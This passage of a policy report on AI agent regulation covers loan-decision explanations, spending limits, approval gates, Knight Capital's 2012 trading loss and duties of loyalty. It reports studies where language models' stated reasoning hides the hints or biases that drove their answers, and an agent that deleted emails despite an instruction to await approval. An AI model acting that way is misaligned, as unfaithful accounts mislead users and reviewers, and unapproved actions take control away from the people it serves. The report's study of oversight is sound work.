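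The applicant may also need to know where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender rejects a borrower after checking their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained that history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report. Otherwise the borrower may not know whose records to challenge.

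An applicant needs to know the bank's policy to contest a decision, since the bank can apply an unlawful criterion to accurate data. An applicant who plans to reapply benefits most from knowing how much would have to change, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $3,000 less. The Court of Justice suggested that this kind of comparison could satisfy the GDPR, but American law doesn't require a notice to include one.

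It is not clear how often people use these explanations or how often a decision changes as a result. In the studies described earlier, hardly anyone opened the software licences or looked up their doctor's payments, but someone who has just been refused a loan has much more reason to read the letter explaining why. Colorado may be able to find out, because companies there must keep compliance records for three years, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The attorney general could ask them how many notices they sent, how many corrections and reviews people requested, and how many decisions changed. A high rate of reversals would show that the reviews were useful and that the original decisions were poor.

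### Whether the model's account is true

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured one aspect of this with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. The test had three steps:

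1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switched answers

Models given a hint switched their answers 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. When the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, the reasoning acknowledged it in only 35.5% of cases.

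These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. The 69.7% comes from another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A method that searched for telltale phrases and referred unclear cases to three other models gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8%, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A law requiring "80% faithful" reasoning would mean little unless it also specified the test.

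Users often see only the final answer, which tends to leave out more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
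| Neither | 11.8% |

A keyword search found no mention of the hint in any of the 819 visible answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but such a search misses paraphrases. The models were also asked only to select an answer, so some may have left out the hint because nobody asked for their reasons.

*Lie to Me* and its companion paper used exam questions with planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions more like the ones these laws cover. They gave seven models 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. For each attribute they tested, such as the applicant's apparent gender, software produced paired versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that attribute.

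effect = approval rate with the attribute − approval rate without it

The researchers looked for attributes that had a statistically significant effect but were cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They found such attributes in every model, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender effects all favoured women, and the ethnicity effects all favoured minority applicants. Google's two Gemma models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

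In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority ones. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair with the same finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. An adverse-action notice based on that reasoning would list the ratio as the reason for denial. The applicant would find this plausible, and a bank employee who checked the file would find the ratio correct.

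The software that produced the paired versions may sometimes have changed more than it was supposed to, though Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the candidate attributes for this reason. Their automated check on whether the reasoning cited an attribute matched human judgments 84% of the time. All the models in these studies are older than the best ones now, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But without similar tests, a legislature should not assume that newer models describe their own decisions accurately.

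### Testing the stated reasons

A lender can check a stated reason by changing it and running the decision again. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes tests of this kind and notes that developers can also train models on them. For a rejected loan, a test might run as follows:

1. The model's account blames a debt-to-income ratio of 45%.
2. The bank lowers the ratio to 30%, leaves everything else alone and runs the application several times, because the output can vary.
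3. If the agent still usually rejects it, the ratio did not decide the case by itself.
4. The bank then changes details that the account did not mention, such as length of residence or religion.

A single application is enough to test an obvious reason but not to detect a small bias. An effect of 3.7 points changes about four decisions in 100, so the bank would need thousands of pairs to measure it reliably. Regulators could run the same tests if they had access to the agent. For hotel bookings, they could keep the rooms and prices the same and vary only which site was the partner.

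A legal duty to state reasons should therefore apply to the factors and make the company responsible for getting them right, without treating the model's account as sufficient proof. The account is still worth keeping in the log, because the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of the cases that Young examined. Finding "prefer the partner site" there would give an investigator a useful lead, though its absence would not clear the company.

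Alternatively, a bank could use the agent to collect documents and leave the decision to a conventional scoring system, whose reasons the bank can calculate. This might reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the loss is often small and that companies choose how opaque their systems are.

### Explanations and human reviewers

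Several of these laws rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Colorado's reviewers will have authority to override the system but may not do so often. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened job applicants with help from simulated AI models that had racial preferences. Participants followed even a moderately biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

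That experiment tested recommendations, so it does not settle whether explanations would have made people more careful or just more confident. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes wrong recommendations easier to tell from right ones. If it makes every recommendation more convincing, the overall results can be misleading. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and reviewers respond like this:

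| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 79 |

Explanations appear to help reviewers do better, but only because reviewers defer to the agent more often. With explanations, they catch three of its mistakes instead of eight, so the people the review is meant to protect are worse off. The agent would have made 80 correct decisions without any reviewers.

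The loan decision that depended on religion shows how this could happen, since a reviewer who read the paragraph about the debt-to-income ratio would have little reason to object. A regulator could test for the problem by planting wrong recommendations, randomly varying whether reviewers see the explanation, and recording their accuracy and confidence. Until someone has tested a system this way, it seems safer to have reviewers read the file and form a provisional view before they see the model's explanation.

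### The gaming objection

Companies and public agencies often argue that if they reveal their criteria, people will game the system. New York City does not tell families how its school admissions lottery combines priority rules and random numbers, and officials justify this partly by the risk of gaming. The risk is real in some systems. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who organised online to exploit the company's algorithm, which Uber then had to keep updating to close loopholes.

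But in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) the same two scholars had already called blanket claims about gaming overblown. They argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The criterion is an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure is about something that applicants can change.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
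4. The change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

Most people cannot game their age or criminal record. Someone who pays off a debt to get a loan is not gaming the system, because they have become a better risk. But any applicant can game the formal tone that the Gemma models favoured by having a chatbot rewrite the application for free, and tone is a poor guide to whether someone will repay. A bank could truthfully say that revealing this criterion would invite gaming, but it should stop using the criterion rather than keep it secret.

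Cofone and Strandburg base their main argument on cases like this. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts for others has different interests from theirs. Here the principal is the public, and the "agent" is the bank or public body that makes the decisions, not its software. The decision-maker may prefer a cheap, inaccurate or biased system, and secrecy keeps the public from finding out. Worse criteria are easier to game, so a decision-maker with poor criteria can make an unusually persuasive case for hiding them.

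They propose starting with information that nobody can game, such as how often the system makes mistakes and how those mistakes fall on different groups. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 8% in another. The lender would then have to disclose more unless it could justify the difference. It could give the most sensitive details only to an auditor. This would also suit systems such as tax audits, where even a well-chosen criterion may be easy to evade once people know it. Greater openness may not reduce accuracy. They cite work by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, who found that publishing an algorithm can improve its predictions even when gaming takes little effort.

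The proposal is hard to apply to lending because a bank rarely learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. To estimate how often it rejects people wrongly, it would have to lend to some applicants it would otherwise reject, or find out whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders. The paired tests that Arcuschin and colleagues used avoid this problem because they show which factors affect a decision even when nobody knows which decisions were right. However, they can't show whether a factor is a good predictor.

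AI agents may also make it easier to game lenders' criteria. An applicant's own agent could send many lenders slightly different versions of an application and learn what works, even if no lender had published its criteria. Keeping criteria secret would then mostly disadvantage applicants without such an agent, and lenders would have a stronger reason to choose criteria that people can satisfy only by becoming better borrowers.

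## Conduct rules: limits, approvals and forbidden acts

A bank can explain a loan rejection accurately and still reject the applicant, and a booking agent can log a $450 payment perfectly and still make it. Conduct rules apply to the act itself. For AI agents they take five main forms:

| Form | Example for a booking agent | Who must comply | When it operates | What proves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
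| Prohibition | Never favour a site because it pays commission | Developer or deployer | At all times | A log or test showing the forbidden act |
| Limit on permissions or spending | Spend no more than $500 on the trip | Deployer | Before each action | A payment over the limit, or a limit the software does not enforce |
| Approval gate | Ask before making a non-refundable booking | Deployer | Before the listed acts | A booking with no earlier approval in the log |
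| Decision reserved to a human | A person decides whether to ban a customer | Deployer | When a decision affects someone | No evidence that a person considered the case |
| Shutdown duty | Stop all bookings if the agent malfunctions | Whoever runs the agent | Once trouble starts | The agent kept acting after the company should have stopped it |

These rules bind companies, which have to implement them in software. The easiest way is to add the rule to the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. The OpenClaw agent described earlier deleted emails despite an instruction to wait for approval. Enforcing the rule in the surrounding software is more reliable. For example, the model cannot delete emails if that software has no command for deleting them and gives the model no other access to the mailbox.

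The check also has to count the right things. Suppose a traveller sets a limit of $500, and the agent books one room for $450 and then another for $425 before the first charge appears. Each payment is below the limit, so the software has to add them up:

money spent + payments pending + new payment ≤ limit

Here the total would be $875, so the software would reject the second booking. An approval gate needs similar precision. If the traveller agrees to pay $450 and the price then rises to $480, the agent should have to ask again.

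### Checks before an order reaches the market

Stock markets have used rules like these for automated software since before AI agents existed. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers and dealers that connect directly to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out its main requirements. A firm must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order leaves:

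- block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a pre-set credit or capital limit;
- block orders that are probably mistakes because their price or size is out of range, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- ensure compliance with other regulatory requirements.

The firm must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

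The duty comes from having access to the market, so it applies whether a person, a simple program or an AI model generates the orders. It also covers customers who direct their own trades through a broker's connection. A legislature could similarly require whoever connects an agent to a payment system to check each payment, regardless of which company built the model.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

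Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, broke the market access rule and lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The fault was in its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The accident then unfolded as follows:

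1. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
3. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran Power Peg on incoming orders. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders.
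4. Staff tried to fix the problem while the router stayed connected. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with unwanted net positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

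Disclosure afterwards could not have prevented this, because the trades were complete before anyone outside Knight could have read it. Even immediate information did not help Knight's own staff. Senior employees saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed only completed trades, sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

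An automatic limit could have worked much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions accumulated, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up at a steady rate of about $2.5 million a second, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If losses were proportional to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. A person could not have approved each trade, because there were roughly 1,500 a second.

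The market access rule was already in force, however, and did not prevent the loss. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since at least July 14, 2011, the first day firms had to comply. The SEC could have penalised Knight before the loss, but only if an examiner had found the gap in its controls. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

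In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the accident. The loss itself was a far stronger reason to avoid the accident, so a larger fine would probably have made little difference. The rule is more useful for specifying safeguards that a company might otherwise overlook.

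### Stopping an agent that has gone wrong

The SEC also criticised Knight for having no procedure for staff to decide when to disconnect a faulty system. EU rules on algorithmic trading now require firms to have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will similarly require that human overseers be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a stop button or an equivalent procedure.

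A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it and what happens next. A booking agent that stops halfway through booking a trip might leave someone with a paid hotel room and no flight. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, which for a booking agent could mean making no new payments but still tracking cancellation deadlines. A regulator could test compliance with a drill that records how long the company takes to stop its agent and what the agent does in the meantime.

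### California requires a person to check a dismissal

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of AI laws that includes a ban on disciplining or dismissing workers by AI alone (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The ban is in Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. No other state had such a ban, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

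From July 1, 2027, the act will apply to public and private employers of any size. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the duties depend on how much an employer relies on an automated system:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on the system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on the system must have a person corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other relevant information. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading, the employer may not act on it.
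- The employer must then tell the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The worker can ask for a description of the personal data used.

The act therefore requires disclosures, but they do not replace the human check. A companion law, Senate Bill 951, is a transparency mandate. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that employers will have to include information about AI in their advance notices of mass layoffs when automation substantially causes the job losses. Employers may still carry out the layoffs.

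The human review requirement became weaker as the bill progressed. In June the draft required a reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). Under the version that passed, a reviewer can use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing someone for working slowly, but a broken scanner failed to record half of that person's packages. A manager who checks only the scanner data will confirm a mistake that they might have discovered by speaking to the worker.

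SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares the new law with a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity. Amazon denied firing people automatically and said supervisors could override the system, but as in Colorado, reviewers may seldom do so. To prove a breach, California's Labor Commissioner may need to know what the reviewer read and how long the review took, as well as whether someone signed.

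The penalty is also low, at $500 per violation. If a proper review takes four hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, and the state catches one violation in ten, skipping the review saves $240 and costs an average of $50 in penalties. The Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which would cost an employer much more and may matter more than the fine.

### Limits in medicine and therapy

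According to the Governor of California, the same package protects clinicians' right to use their own judgment when AI tools are used in patient care. Under an earlier California law, passed in 2024, a health insurer may use AI to process claims, but only a licensed clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

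A ban on AI therapy is easier to enforce than a duty to corroborate a dismissal, because an inspector can open the app and see whether it offers therapy. But the ban can push people who lose access to a therapy app towards general-purpose chatbots, which the law does not cover and which were not designed for therapy. The ban protects these people only if the chatbots give safer answers than the app did.

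Employers could respond in a similar way to Senate Bill 947, which covers processes derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics and other AI techniques. An employer might replace its scoring system with a fixed policy of dismissing anyone who is late three times, which arguably falls outside the definition. Workers would then face a cruder test without the right to a human check.

### Precise rules and flexible standards

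"Spend no more than $500" is a precise rule, and "take reasonable care with the traveller's money" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the choice between them mainly by cost. Lawmakers do more work in advance to write a precise rule. With a standard, people have to predict what a court will decide, and the court has to work out afterwards what the standard required. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if the same situation comes up often enough:

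number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

If a precise definition of "the same room" costs $1 million more to write than a general duty of care, but saves $10 of legal work each time the question arises, it pays for itself after 100,000 cases. A popular booking agent could reach that number quickly, so by Kaplow's argument, precise rules suit routine actions by agents. Standards are better suited to rare or varied situations, such as a new kind of malfunction.

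Software will follow a precise rule even when the result is absurd. An agent with a strict $500 price cap would reject a $501 room with free cancellation and book a $499 room without it, whereas a human assistant would probably phone the traveller.

Knight's case shows the weaknesses of both precise limits and broad standards. One internal control capped the price of an order at 9.5% above or below the best price in the market. The cap did not stop millions of unwanted orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble, because customers had sent them before the market opened. The SEC's requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" was broad enough to cover the failure, but vague enough for Knight's staff to believe they had complied. The market access rule sensibly combines the two approaches by naming specific dangers, such as duplicate orders,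 and letting firms choose the controls.

### Approvals that nobody reads

An approval gate protects people only if they consider what they are approving. Browser security warnings are evidence of how people treat such requests. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about faulty encryption certificates, compared with 33% for Firefox users. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings.

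Some of those users may have read the warning and had a good reason to continue, so 70% does not measure carelessness. But the range of results suggests that a warning's design and frequency both matter. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, which reduced repeated warnings and may explain part of the gap. The hiring experiment described earlier suggests that employers' reviewers may be no more careful.

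A company can reduce the burden by having its agent ask only about acts that are hard to undo. Suppose an agent requests 40 approvals a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user sees a harmful request about once every 25 days, among 999 harmless ones. If the agent asks only about payments and deletions, the user might get two requests a day. If all the harmful requests involve payments or deletions, the user would still see one about every 25 days, but among only 49 harmless ones.

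A law that requires approval for every action could therefore make users less safe than one that requires it for a few. The law could also specify what the request must contain. A traveller who is asked "Pay $450, no refunds?" can decide quickly because the question includes the price and refund terms, which "Continue?" leaves out.

### What broad rules can cost

Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025. He objected to its "overly broad restrictions" and to notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. That bill also covered hiring and promotion. The 2026 act focuses its human checks on discipline and dismissal, where a mistake can leave someone without an income. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua.

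Human review is worth those costs only if it improves the decisions. Letting managers overrule a scoring system that makes fewer mistakes than they do could lead to more unfair dismissals. But if most of the system's mistakes are easy for a manager to spot, such as the broken scanner, even a short review could prevent many of them. California could find out whether review helps by having employers report how often reviewers reject the system's output and checking a sample of those cases.

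A low cap on an agent's spending stops a malfunction early but also blocks legitimate purchases, so the right cap depends on how bad a mistake would be and how easily the user can raise the cap.

### Laws written for fixed uses

The EU AI Act bases most of its duties on what a system is for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this fits agents badly because lawmakers assumed that AI systems have clear boundaries when a company deploys them, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibilities divide neatly between companies. An agent can acquire new tools and move between tasks. It may switch from ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, to booking hotels, which is not.

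In one of their examples, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Later that year, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

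Although the losses were trivial and current models are more capable, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a test in one setting can establish how an agent will behave in another. A developer could truthfully report good results from tests in its own offices, and a deployer could then expose the agent to customers who are much better at manipulating it.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's human oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without humans. Constant supervision would remove much of the reason for using an agent, while occasional supervision may miss a fast mistake. Supervision is also harder because, as described earlier, each company involved holds only part of the information.

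Their criticism applies less to the Act's prohibitions, which do not depend on whether a system is high-risk. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. California's Assembly Bill 1883 now restricts similar workplace surveillance. The market access rule also avoids the classification problem, because it attaches duties to a dangerous act. A law for agents could require a spending limit whenever software can make payments and an approval gate whenever it can permanently delete someone's data, whatever the developer says the agent is for.

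### Rules that software can enforce

Rules about specific acts are also easier to put into a form that software can check. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a standard file that accompanies each agent and lists what it may do. Each rule has five main parts. For the hotel booking, one might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | The traveller's booking agent |
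| Action | Pay |
| Resource | A hotel room |
| Condition | The trip would cost more than $500 in total |
| Effect | Require escalation |

The effect can be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation", which here means asking the traveller. The file can also contain exceptions, each with a named approver, a justification and an expiry date. Because every version has a number, an auditor could compare two versions and see when the company raised the limit from $500 to $5,000.

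Mavračić also provides a validator, a program that checks the file for errors such as missing sections or an expiry date earlier than the start date. It can confirm that a rule is complete and consistent, but not that $5,000 is a sensible limit or that the rule matches the law. Separate software is also needed to enforce the file. If the model only reads the file, it may fail to follow it, as with any other instruction. The company would then have a limit on record that was not connected to any controls, much as Knight did.

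Some legal duties will not fit this format. It is harder for software to determine whether a manager has corroborated a dismissal than to compare a price with $500. The software could block the dismissal until someone entered a reviewer's name and listed the records consulted. But a manager in a hurry could fill in both fields without opening the records, so the Labor Commissioner would still have to investigate some cases by interviewing the people involved.

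## Commercial interests: disclosing them or imposing a duty of loyalty

The travel company in the hotel example earns $20 when its agent picks the partner site, and the traveller pays $25 more. Larger companies have similar incentives. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of an assistant called Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out in their August 2026 brief for Stanford that shoppers do not learn how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether advertising deals affect its recommendations. The brief offers no evidence that Amazon steers anyone, but shoppers would find it hard to tell if it did.

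### The endorsement guides

The United States already has a disclosure policy that might apply to such conflicts of interest. The FTC's endorsement guides call for people who recommend a product to disclose any connection to the seller that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of the recommendation. For example, a blogger paid by a hotel for a good review should disclose the payment. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices. They are not binding, so the FTC would still have to prove that a company violated the ban itself.

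Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should in theory cover agents, but are unsure whether regulators will apply them, especially when an agent acts without involving the user. If the agent displays "I recommend this hotel", the traveller sees an endorsement, and the company can put a notice next to it. If the agent pays for a hotel without showing the traveller a recommendation, the company could argue that there was no endorsement.

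The FTC could instead treat hidden steering as an unfair practice, as it has done with manipulative website designs and apps that collected too much data. But the 2024 AI cases that the Stanford brief lists were about false marketing, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims for its "AI lawyer". A company that says nothing about how its agent chooses hotels hasn't made a false claim about it.

The brief objects to relying on disclosure mainly because users cannot see the options an agent rejected. Someone who suspects a sponsored search result can scroll down and compare it with the others, but the traveller sees only the room the agent booked. A notice about the $20 commission shows that the company had a motive to steer the traveller, but not that a $425 room was available. The notice would be useful only if the law also required the company to disclose the rejected offer.

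### When disclosure makes advice worse

A warning about a conflict of interest can also change the advice itself. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Those paid for high estimates suggested higher values when the estimators knew about this incentive. The warned estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than those who had received no warning.

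Suppose the jar contains $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the estimator believes it. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28 and the estimator subtracts $2:

estimate = suggestion − discount = $28 − $2 = $26

The estimator is now $6 too high instead of $4. Disclosure does harm whenever it increases the exaggeration by more than it increases the discount. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

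In later experiments, Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, found conditions in which disclosure helps more. People who heard about an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt pressure to follow it anyway, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased if they could decide in private or if the disclosure came from someone else. Sah and Loewenstein also found that disclosure improved advice when advisers could avoid conflicts, because many chose to do so. Doctors who turned down drug companies' lunches may have responded the same way.

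Travellers should feel less pressure to please an AI booking agent than a human adviser, since software can't be offended. Exaggeration is a more realistic worry. If a travel company saw that some customers rejected partner hotels after reading the notice, it could adjust the agent to describe those hotels more enthusiastically. This could happen even if the notice didn't make managers feel less guilty, because they could keep whichever wording sold the most rooms. The company could avoid the conflict by refusing commissions, but if it depends on them for its income, it has a much stronger reason to keep them than a doctor has to accept lunch.

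### The four obligations in the Stanford brief

Genasci Smith and colleagues do not want to replace disclosure. It is the first of four obligations in the duty of loyalty they propose for developers and deployers:

1. *Disclose commercial relationships.* Companies would have to reveal referral fees, revenue sharing and other material relationships that could influence the agent.
2. *Do not steer against the user.* Agents could not favour the company's own products or its partners in ways that materially undermine the user's interests.
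3. *Use data only for the task.* Any other use, such as advertising or training models, would require informed consent.
4. *Ask before high-stakes actions.* In areas such as financial services, companies would have to obtain the user's agreement before the agent acts.

The second obligation addresses the $450 booking most directly, because it applies even if the traveller never learns about the cheaper room. The brief compares the third obligation to the rule that a lawyer may not trade shares using a client's information, even if the trade does the client no harm. A company that studied its customers' hotel bookings to plan its own hotels could similarly breach the duty without overcharging anyone.

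Under the proposal, the company would owe the duty only while its agent acts for a user, and only within the task the user delegated. American pension law similarly treats a company as a fiduciary "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The brief proposes starting with sectors that are already regulated, such as finance and health care, where professionals have experience of fiduciary duties. This makes the law easier to introduce, but travellers might have to wait for a later extension, even though the brief's own example of steering is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel.

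### Why the company owes the duty

A legislature could not usefully impose the duty of loyalty on an AI agent itself, because the agent is not a legal person and has no money to compensate anyone. The duty has to fall on a company that can change the agent's configuration and pay damages.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that existing law already imposes a duty of loyalty. Agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and a traveller has little control over how a travel company runs its software. They therefore conclude that the duty needs a statute or regulation.

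Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, disagrees and argues that courts can begin now. Judges have long looked at the facts to recognise fiduciary relationships in new situations, including ones outside the law of agency. Marks would have them consider how a company markets and designs its AI system, how the system presents itself, and how people rely on it. The deployer would then owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on. The duty of loyalty would rule out kickbacks, and the deployer could not disclaim it in standard terms of service.

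By this test, a company that advertises "your personal travel assistant", stores the customer's card details and lets the agent choose hotels would probably owe a duty of loyalty. A hotel chain with a search box on its own website probably would not, because customers don't expect it to recommend competitors. Many products fall between the two, and their makers would not know which duties applied until a court decided. A company might also rename its "assistant" a "booking tool" to avoid the duty while still taking commissions, although a court could still consider how the product works and how much customers trust it.

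Marks also explains why an older proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", failed. Marks argues that platforms lack the defined purpose, delegation and trust that fiduciary law requires, whereas companies market AI systems as advisers and agents and encourage people to rely on them. This argument is strongest for an agent with authority to spend the user's money, and weaker for a chatbot that answers a single question about hotels.

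Private lawsuits alone would not enforce such a duty well, since few travellers would discover a $25 overpayment or sue over it. A class action could combine thousands of small claims, but somebody would first have to detect the steering. The Stanford brief therefore also recommends verifiable identities for agents, privacy legislation and incident reports to the FTC.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

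Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a federal law that includes a version of this duty. His office released a draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment on June 29 (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). He introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It does not appear to have advanced since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Warner would have to reintroduce it.

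The introduced bill, S. 5051, seems close to the June draft. Both are 25 pages long, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main provisions in S. 5051. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published on the day of introduction, describes the same combination of access to platforms, duties to users and an FTC registry. Any changes were therefore probably to details. The wording discussed below comes from the June draft, published by Warner's office as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

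The draft covers "custodial user agents", software that a user authorises to deal with a large online platform. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists travel booking among the intended uses, but an agent that dealt only with small hotel sites would fall outside the definition.

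For an agent that is covered, the system would work like this:

1. *Registration.* The company that offers the agent registers with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's official interface. The FTC may let companies certify their own compliance at first. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. *Access.* The platform must let the agent do what its user could do, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent must offer competing agents functionally equivalent access.
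3. *Duties.* The agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of a prudent person and may not use personal data for advertising or any other secondary commercial purpose.
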